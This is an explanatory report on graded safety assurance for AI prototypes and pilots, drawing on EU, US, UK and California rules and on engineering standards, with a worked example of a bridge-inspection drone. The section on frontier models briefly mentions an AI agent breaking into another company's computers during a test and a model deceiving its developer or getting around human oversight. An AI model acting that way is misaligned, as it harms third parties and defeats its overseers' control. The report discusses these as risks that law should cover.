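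The authority should look at what the parts do together. If the diagnoses go back to the hospital, they can influence care, so it is hard to describe the models that made them as laboratory experiments. If they stay in the laboratory, the models are effectively in a silent trial, with the same legal uncertainty as before. An authority could make such a split harder to hide by requiring the test plan to list every program that receives live data, directly or through another program.

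Meszaros and colleagues think such schemes are unlikely to succeed, because the Act applies to systems that affect people in the EU wherever the developer is based. Their argument seems less convincing for another of their examples, in which a Belgian company hires an Indian company to test its model on patients in India. If nobody uses the output in the EU, the Act's field-test rules don't obviously apply. The Belgian company could still use what it learned to prepare a product for sale in Europe.

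#### A university model that is later sold

Article 2(6) requires a purely scientific purpose both when the university develops the system and when it puts the system into service. If the university later sells its lung-measuring program for diagnosis, the exclusion no longer applies. Meszaros and colleagues ask whether the model would lose its exclusion retroactively, or whether nobody could ever use it outside research.

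The more natural reading is that the seller would have to comply from the time of release, and nothing in the exclusion suggests a penalty for the earlier research. The practical problem, as under the ETSI standard, is missing records. If a company sells the model under its own name, it takes on the developer's duty to document the training data and design choices, and has to get the records from the university or recreate them.

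The wording produces stranger results when a product moves in the other direction, from commercial product to research tool. If a university buys a commercial diagnostic tool and uses it only for research, the exemption in Article 2(6) does not cover the tool, because its makers developed it to diagnose patients. If developers start building a diagnostic product and decide halfway through to make it a research tool, it is unclear whether the exemption applies.

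*Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) warns that researchers who post their models on sites such as GitHub or Hugging Face could be liable under the EU AI Act. *EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms* argues that the Act could cover many more researchers than they realise.

Academics have a fairly good argument that they aren't making a system available on the market, because the Act defines this as supplying it "in the course of a commercial activity". The argument is weaker for a company that gives away models to attract customers, since the definition includes free supply. An open-source licence doesn't exempt a model released as a high-risk system.

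According to Interoperable Europe, a European Commission website, stakeholders have asked for more detail on the research exclusions as the Commission prepares its 2026 guidance. Clear guidance would especially help hospitals and small research teams, which can't easily afford to go to court to find out what the exclusions mean.

### Regulatory sandboxes

In an AI Act sandbox, a developer agrees on a plan with an authority and develops or tests its system under supervision for a limited time. Authorities cannot fine a developer that follows the plan and their guidance in good faith, but the developer must still pay for any damage it causes. At the end, the developer receives a report that it can use as evidence that its product complies with the Act.

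The protection from fines may be less valuable than it sounds, since most of the Act's duties don't apply before release. The main benefit is probably the advice, since a start-up could learn early, rather than from an inspector, that its instructions leave out something important. The 2026 amendments also allow the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises AI, to run an EU-wide sandbox for systems under its authority, with priority for smaller companies. A sandbox project can include a field test, and the developer then needs only one combined plan.

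The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has separate schemes for early AI experiments and for live testing. In its Supercharged Sandbox, launched with the chip company Nvidia in 2025, firms get data, computing power and technical help to explore ideas. Its AI Live Testing scheme is for firms whose systems are ready for real markets, and it helps them assess how the systems perform there. The firms must still follow the ordinary financial rules. The FCA also has an older regulatory sandbox, opened in 2016, for financial innovations of all kinds.

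For example, a bank might first test a debt-advice chatbot on artificial accounts in the Supercharged Sandbox. Once the chatbot worked, the bank could apply for AI Live Testing and offer it to a few hundred customers. With two schemes, the FCA can admit an unfinished idea to the first without suggesting that the product is ready for the public. But a firm has to apply twice, and a place in the first doesn't guarantee a place in the second.

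### Pilots in US federal agencies

The US memorandum on federal AI, M-25-21, applies to government agencies, not private companies. Its exemption for pilots is much looser than the EU's Article 60. In the EU, an outside authority approves the test, whereas an American agency's own chief AI officer certifies the pilot. That officer is also responsible for promoting the use of AI, which creates a conflict of interest. The EU normally requires informed consent, but an American agency only has to let people opt in or out where possible.

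The memorandum also sets no maximum size or duration for a pilot. An agency might test a program that sorts disability claims in one office for three months, which is a sensible way to find problems before millions of people depend on it. But if the agency keeps extending the pilot or adding offices, the program could affect as many people as a deployed system without meeting all the same requirements. A fixed end date, like the one in Article 60, would make this harder.

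After the pilot, an agency that wants to keep using a high-impact system must follow the memorandum's minimum practices unless it grants itself a waiver. These practices include testing, an impact assessment, continued monitoring, training for the staff who use the system, human oversight, and a way for people to appeal decisions. If the system doesn't comply and has no waiver, the agency must stop using it.

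### Duties for unreleased frontier models

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act took effect in January 2026. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and most of its duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must explain how they protect unreleased model weights from theft and how they manage the risks of using models internally. They must also regularly send the state a summary of their assessments of internal use.

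The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses *systemic risk* (a risk of large-scale harm) if training takes more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will, which could be months before release. The developer must also test the model, reduce systemic risks (including those that arise during development), protect the model from attack and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice gives the details.

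OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company says it meets both sets of requirements. The framework covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident, a much lower threshold than the one in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI tests covered models before deployment and doesn't deploy a model if the remaining risk is above what it considers acceptable. It protects unreleased weights with encryption and continuous monitoring, and requires several people to approve access.

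The framework covers internal use more narrowly. When the risk is that a model gets around human oversight, OpenAI applies its risk process to externally deployed models and, "in some cases", to internal ones. It also calls most of its risk levels for loss of control exploratory.

California's law may also not cover the kind of break-in that happened in 2026. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger to life. But most of the incidents the law defines involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. The main exception is a model that deceives its own developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. An agent that broke into another company's computers during a test, but injured nobody, might therefore not trigger a report.

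EU law is least clear about models that a company never releases. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. If the company intends to sell the model, the Commission expects it to manage risks from the start of the main training run. If the company keeps the model for its own research, it is less clear that these duties apply. California's law explicitly mentions internal use, so a large laboratory that kept its most capable model for internal use would have clearer duties there than in the EU.

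## How is a graded assurance scheme designed?

The law leaves most of the detail to developers, so an organisation that wants lighter rules for its prototypes usually has to write its own scheme. It must decide what to grade, how many levels to use and which requirements nobody can skip. It must also decide what evidence each level needs, who reviews it, when a project needs a new grade and when an exception ends.

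Suppose a research institute is building a 3-kilogram drone that looks for cracks in bridges. One AI program steers the drone along the structure, and another marks cracks in its photographs. The drone could hurt somebody today by hitting them, or in ten years by missing a crack. Its photographs could also show a saboteur where a bridge is weak. (All the numbers for the drone are illustrative.)

### What should the grade depend on?

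Grading only the consequence of a failure would be simplest, but it would give the institute no reason to reduce exposure, autonomy or access. The institute can't do much about how hard a 3-kilogram drone hits, but it can reduce exposure by closing a road, autonomy by having a person approve each route, or access by disconnecting a computer.

The IAEA's *Use of a Graded Approach in the Application of the Safety Requirements* (2023), a guide for research reactors, combines consequence with exposure. A reactor's potential hazard is high if an accident could cause significant harm beyond the site, medium if the harm would stay on the site, and low if it would stay in the reactor hall and the connected experimental areas. The institute could adapt this to its drone, with a low grade if the drone can't leave a netted test hall, a medium grade if it could hit only trained staff on a closed site,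 and a high grade if it could hit the public.

Setting the category is the first of two steps. In the second, the IAEA recommends analysing, for each safety requirement, how much the relevant part of the reactor matters to safety. The institute could likewise give its two programs different grades. The steering program would have a high grade near traffic, while the crack-marking program could keep a low one as long as nobody used its marks.

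*Safety integrity levels* (SILs), from the electronics standard IEC 61508, apply to a single protective function and depend on how much it has to reduce the risk. Suppose the steering program would drift over traffic once every two years, and a separate mechanism is supposed to land the drone before it gets there. When a safeguard is needed this rarely, SIL 1 requires it to fail less than one time in ten, and each higher level is ten times stricter. With a SIL 2 mechanism, the drone would end up over traffic less than once in 200 years. If the institute built ten such drones, the limit for the fleet would be once in 20 years, and each drone would need a SIL 3 mechanism to bring that back to once in 200. Greater exposure alone can therefore raise the required level.

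### How many levels?

Existing schemes differ a good deal. DO-178C, in the table, is the main standard for civil aircraft software, and JSP 936 is a UK defence directive.

| Scheme | What the level depends on | Levels | Treatment of research |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA guide | How far harm from a research reactor could spread | 3 | All requirements apply, in more or less depth |
| IEC 61508 | How reliably a protective function must work | 4 | No separate level |
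| DO-178C | The worst effect of a software failure on a flight | 5 | No separate level |
| NASA software classes | Five factors, including how far people depend on the software | 6 | A class for exploring design concepts |
| JSP 936 | No scale of dependability | None | Same directive, applied in proportion to maturity |

A scheme with few levels puts quite different systems in the same level, but every extra level adds a boundary for people to argue about. A level is worth having only if it changes what a team must do. If the institute would treat "medium" and "medium-high" drones identically, it needs only one of those levels.

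NASA's software classes run from A, for spacecraft that carry people, to F, for general office computing. *Verification and Validation of the OS and certification package* (Tashakkor, 2024) lists the factors behind them: how NASA uses the software, how critical it is to major programmes, how far people depend on it, how complex it is, and how much the agency has invested. An expensive program isn't necessarily dangerous, but NASA counts investment because it also wants to protect its money and missions.

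Each piece of software is also labeled separately as safety-critical or not, and NASA uses the class and the label together to determine the minimum requirements. A dangerous system is therefore still identified as dangerous even if it is classed as research. Class E covers software that explores a design concept or hypothesis, according to LDRA, which sells software-testing tools. Class D includes flight software for some physically constrained drones. NASA might therefore put the institute's early crack-marking program in Class E and the steering program of its netted drone in Class D.

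### A directive without levels

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936, requires confidence in a system to match the reliance that people place on it. The people responsible for the risk judge whether the evidence is good enough.

JSP 936 applies from before the concept stage until disposal. It explicitly covers units that run trials and research at every technology readiness level, including the early research that the ETSI standard and the EU's AI Act partly exclude. Teams should apply it in proportion to a system's maturity, but some duties, such as taking legal advice, are compulsory from the start of a project. A team that can't comply with a requirement may tailor the directive, but it must assess and manage the extra risk.

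The directive also covers civilian robots that the military buys. If the army wanted to use the institute's drone to check bridges before tanks crossed them, it would have to identify how military conditions differ from those the drone was designed for, and test how much worse the drone performs under military conditions. For example, smoke could spoil the photographs, and an enemy might jam the radio.

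This avoids arguments about boundaries, but two teams with the same drone could reach different conclusions about how much evidence is enough. The Ministry of Defence describes the directive as in many ways an "ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools are still in development. According to the research-news site PulseAugur, Callum Cockburn and Sam Farrow published a review of the practical difficulties of applying the directive in June 2026.

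### The requirements that always apply

The IAEA's rule that nobody can waive a safety requirement sets a very high minimum. NASA's minimum is lower because *SWE-139* requires project managers to meet the requirements marked for their software's class, and a lower class can have fewer of them.

An older procedure from NASA's Langley Research Center required little for Class E software. The team had to establish that the software was not safety-critical, record its class, report it to the agency's inventory and write a plan. NASA accepted a log, a proposal or a research plan as the plan. The safety check is the most important requirement because it justifies keeping the others light.

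For the drone, a sensible minimum would be a named owner, an inventory entry, a written grade with reasons, a list of the data and software packages, a duty to report accidents, and a way to stop the drone that doesn't depend on its AI. Setting up everything except the stop mechanism would take perhaps an afternoon. The institute needs the inventory to keep track of which projects to regrade.

### What evidence should each level need?

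At a low grade, a team can often assume the worst case and show that it would be tolerable. The IAEA accepts such *bounding analyses* for low-hazard reactors with large safety margins. At its top speed of 15 metres per second, the drone has about 340 joules of kinetic energy (½ × 3 × 15²). If the net around the test hall can absorb 1,000 joules and everyone stands well outside it, the drone can't hit anyone, however badly the steering program behaves. The team has to inspect the net, but it doesn't yet need evidence about the AI.

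Outside the hall there is no net, so the team needs evidence about the drone itself. *Understanding, Assessing, and Mitigating Safety Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Kroll and Berzins, 2022) suggests adding evidence from the design where testing is not enough, as in cybersecurity. For example, if the drone encrypts its photographs and the decryption key stays at the institute, the team can argue that anyone who steals the drone won't be able to view them.

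A medium grade might require test results and a check of the design. A high grade would also require a record of supervised use and a complete safety case.

### Who should review it?

A graded assurance scheme needs someone to confirm the grade and someone to decide whether the evidence is good enough. A scheme with careful evidence review can still fail if the grade is too lenient, because a lenient grade makes the review easy to pass. In an older procedure at NASA's Ames Research Center, the centre's chief engineer checked and approved each project's software class, and also approved any tailoring of the requirements within the centre's authority.

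Kroll and Berzins describe the ideal reviewer as a sceptical expert who can see as much of the system's detail as necessary. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026), Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues prefer reviewers from outside the team because they have fewer conflicts of interest, but note that these reviewers may lack access to important data. The institute could partly solve this by exchanging reviewers with another institute and giving the visiting reviewers the code, the logs and enough paid time to read both.

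A scheme can also grade how independent the assessor must be. Under IEC 61508, a different person may be enough to assess a SIL 1 function, but a SIL 4 function requires a separate organisation. Between Level C and Level A, the most critical level, DO-178C adds more independent verification than new objectives. The total number of objectives rises from 62 to 71, while the number that someone independent must verify rises from 5 to 30.

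### When does the grade change?

*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) recommends reassessing a system at regular intervals, after major changes, and when someone identifies an unanticipated risk. For the drone, major changes would include a new camera, a retrained model, a new type of bridge or permission to fly closer to traffic.

The trigger teams are most likely to miss is a change in how people use the results. Suppose a county engineer sees the crack marks from a flight in shadow mode and postpones a repair because there are so few. The software hasn't changed, but somebody outside the project now depends on it. The institute could guard against this by reviewing the grade whenever someone outside the project asks for results.

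### How should a waiver expire?

Grading reduces the depth of a requirement, while a waiver suspends it for a time. Suppose every computer in a field test must run an operating system that still receives security updates. The drone's ground station runs one that no longer does, and its supplier won't have a replacement for three months. The institute might let the test go ahead if the team keeps the ground station off every network except the drone's own radio link.

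The waiver should state the requirement, the reason, the temporary protection, the person responsible, the end date and what happens on that date. If nothing happens, the waiver is permanent in practice, because the team has other work to do and the old ground station still functions. A better default is for flights to stop, and the institute could program the drone not to take off after the end date without a new approval. One renewal might be reasonable if someone more senior has to sign it, but nobody should be able to waive the floor.

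### The drone from hall to bridge

The table shows what the institute might require before the drone enters each stage.

| Stage | Security | Robustness | Evidence | Approver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory: flights in a netted hall (low grade) | Separate logins, no internet connection | Measured, with no pass mark | Inspection of the net, and a two-page log | Project lead, after the safety officer confirms the grade |
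| Shadow mode: a person flies the drone at real bridges, and inspectors never see the crack marks (low for steering, medium for data) | Encrypted photographs, and no connection from the AI to the motors | Finds 90% of cracks wider than 0.3 mm in held-out photographs | Results for 500 cracks, and a check of the wiring | Head of another research group, and the bridge's owner |
| Field test: the AI steers above a closed road with a safety pilot, and inspectors check every photograph (medium) | Independent testers fail to take over the drone in five days | Finds 95% of the cracks that inspectors find, and stays 2 metres from structures | Shadow results from five bridges, and 299 hall flights that kept the distance | The institute's safety board, with one outside member |
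| Deployment: the AI steers near open roads, and inspectors check only marked photographs (high) | A new outside attack test, alerts, and deadlines for updates | Same accuracy on 20 bridges, and an automatic landing if the drone comes too close | 598 field flights that kept the distance, and a safety case | The director, on an outside assessor's advice, and the aviation authority where the law requires it |

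The numbers of clean flights come from the zero-failure bound for failure rates of 1% and 0.5%. Not every grade rises at each stage. In shadow mode, the steering program can't move the drone, so its grade stays low, but the photographs now show real bridges and need more protection.

In its third month of deployment, the drone inspects a steel bridge for the first time. The steel disturbs its compass, and the drone comes within 1.2 metres of a girder before the automatic landing brings it down. Nobody is hurt, but the drone has broken its distance limit, so the steering program returns to the field test. All 20 test bridges were concrete, so the 598 clean flights gave very little evidence of how the drone would fly near steel.

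The crack-marking program can stay in use, with a person flying the drone, but only at concrete bridges, because nobody has tested it on steel either. The team adds a check that detects a disturbed compass. Since the software has changed, the institute requires another 598 clean flights, half of them at steel bridges, before the steering program returns to deployment. The 299 flights at steel bridges would by themselves rule out a failure rate of 1% or more on steel.

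### Proposals made for AI

#### The claims-based framework

Kapusta and colleagues, most of whom work for the US Department of Defense, divide assurance into preparation, establishment and maintenance. Their framework starts from one general claim, that the system will do its job within a defined scope and without unacceptable risks throughout its life. During preparation, the drone team would break that claim into narrower ones, for example that the drone keeps its distance and that outsiders can't take control of it. The team would also decide what evidence would support each claim and who would accept it.

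In the second phase, the team tests the drone, fixes the problems it finds and tests again. Early tests can be exploratory, but later ones should resemble real use. The phase ends only when the relevant people accept the argument for the main claim. In the last phase, the team monitors the drone and follows its plan for incidents, updates and reassessment.

The framework's main advantage is that it brings separate reviews together. Kapusta and colleagues give the example of security testers who look only for ordinary software weaknesses while a safety board checks a robot's mechanical parts. Each group may approve its own part without noticing that a misleading image could make the robot move dangerously. For the drone, that image might be a pattern painted on a pillar.

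But the framework sets no levels, pass marks or roles. It helps a team organise an argument and leaves the developers to set the criteria for how strong that argument must be. The institute would still need a grading scheme to decide that 299 flights are enough for a field test and 598 for deployment.

#### AI-DAL

*AI-DAL* (Cox, 2024) adapts the aviation levels to the security of AI systems. Level E is for systems whose failure would have no effect, and Level D is for those whose failure would cause inconvenience and ordinary business costs. Level C covers economic, social or emotional harm, and Level B covers significant harm of these kinds or the failure of a larger critical system. Level A covers any physical harm to people, as well as the collapse of legal or financial systems.

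Cox bases the level only on the consequences of total failure and deliberately leaves out likelihood. This is reasonable for security, because an attacker can make an unlikely failure happen on purpose. It also makes grading quick, since nobody has to estimate the chance of an attack.

AI-DAL's levels are simple but coarse. The institute's drone belongs in Level A because its rotors could cut somebody's finger, and a system whose failure could bring down a bridge belongs in the same level. The aviation scheme separates injuries by severity and puts minor ones in Level C. AI-DAL is also meant for systems in production, so it can't help the institute stage a prototype. And Cox leaves the security requirements for each level to later work, so the institute would know that its drone was in Level A but not which requirements it had to meet.

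#### Grading an agent's independence

*AI-GRACE* (Cuneo, Chun and Khanna, 2026) proposes levels for how independently an organisation allows an AI agent to act. A risk score doesn't automatically set the level. The detailed limits are in an "operating envelope", which lists the permitted actions and the conditions under which the agent must refer a decision to someone else.

This separates what a program can do from what it may do. The drone's steering program could propose a route, fly one that a person has approved, or choose its own. The institute might decide that flying approved routes gives it nearly all the benefit, and never let the program choose its own. Cuneo and colleagues consider less independence a good outcome if it does the job at lower cost or risk. They also warn that having a suitable evaluation tool doesn't show that an agent has passed its evaluation. They illustrate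 the method with a fictional bank and say the method still needs empirical testing.

### Objections to grading

#### Levels hide differences in risk

Any scheme with only a few levels gives the same label to different systems. A manager who sees only "medium" can't tell whether the concern is a falling drone or a leaked photograph, and may spend the safety budget on the wrong one. Grading each component separately helps, as does writing a one-line reason next to the level. A reviewer who reads "Medium, because the photographs show defects in real bridges" knows what to check. The level still leaves out some information, so reviewers should use it to decide how closely to look and then examine the system itself.

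#### Teams argue their way into a lower grade

Teams have a strong incentive to seek a lower grade, because safety-critical software can cost up to 20 or 30 times as much as ordinary software, according to estimates cited by Cox. A team can lower its grade by calling its work research, by dividing a system into parts that look harmless, or by saying that a person makes the final decision.

The last argument is often persuasive. Kroll and Berzins discuss hospital software that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Because the software only assists a doctor's judgement, its use doesn't depend on an approval process, even though it changes that judgement. The drone team could similarly say that an inspector confirms every crack. But in deployment the inspector checks only the cracks that the program marks, because nobody looks at the unmarked photographs. The inspector corrects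 false alarms but not missed cracks, which are more dangerous.

The best protection is to have someone outside the project set the grade. The institute could also use the higher grade whenever reviewers disagree, and have an outsider regrade a few projects each year. If the outsider's grades were usually higher, the institute would know that its own were drifting downwards. These measures don't remove the incentive to grade low, but they make a weak argument for a lower grade less likely to succeed.

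#### Pilots become permanent

The drone's field test could keep growing, like a US federal pilot with no end date. If the first bridge goes well, the county might offer another and soon cancel its old inspection contract. Kroll and Berzins describe a related problem, the *normalisation of deviance*, in which people regularly operate a system slightly outside its safe limits because nothing has gone wrong so far.

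As the US Army does with its interim authorizations, the institute can put an end date on the permission, perhaps after six months. A limit on the number of bridges, such as 20, is also useful because a successful pilot can grow quickly in that time. However, an end date may force a useful service to stop while it waits for a slow review. Starting the deployment review halfway through the pilot would reduce that risk.

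#### A single high standard would be simpler

If one standard applied to every system, nobody would argue about grades, and a prototype could never enter service under lighter rules. A single standard might suit a company that makes only heart implants, since a failure in any of them could kill someone.

A single standard would be hard to justify on cost for a varied research institute, and it could also be circular. The drone needs 598 clean field flights before deployment. If the same standard applied to the field test, the drone would need those flights before it could make the first one. The institute could rely on simulation instead, but it would then have weaker evidence for public use, which matters most. A single standard works better for inexpensive precautions such as separate logins and data records, and the floor already sets one for these.

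### Does grading improve outcomes?

Aviation has the most encouraging record. Cox cites industry figures of 0.80 accidents per million flights in 2023, down 61% from ten years earlier. Graded software standards were in use throughout that period, but so were standard operating procedures and a strong safety culture, which Cox also credits. DO-178C, which replaced its predecessor in 2012, kept the same five levels, so the levels can't easily explain the later improvement.

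The aviation record is better evidence for treating critical software strictly than for treating other software leniently, because a uniformly high standard might have prevented as many accidents as the graded one, at greater cost. To compare the two approaches, researchers would need to know how often low-graded software contributed to serious harm and whether stricter rules would have prevented it.

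For AI, the evidence is much thinner. Kim and colleagues tried their assurance process on a company's document-tagging tool and a public agency's system for allocating housing help, and interviewed six experts. They report early signs that the process is usable and finds problems specific to each system. They don't claim to have shown that a better process causes better outcomes, and say that doing so would take long studies across several fields. Their trial also tested outside review rather than grading. The claims-based framework and AI-DAL are proposals without results from use.

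An organisation with many projects could collect some of this evidence itself by recording each project's first grade, any later changes, the hours spent on assurance and every incident. If low-grade projects caused several serious incidents, the grades or the floor would be too lenient. If high-grade projects spent hundreds of hours on tests that never found a fault or changed a decision, some of those tests might be unnecessary. A small institute would need years to learn much about serious accidents this way, but it could find out within months whether its reviewers agree on the grades.
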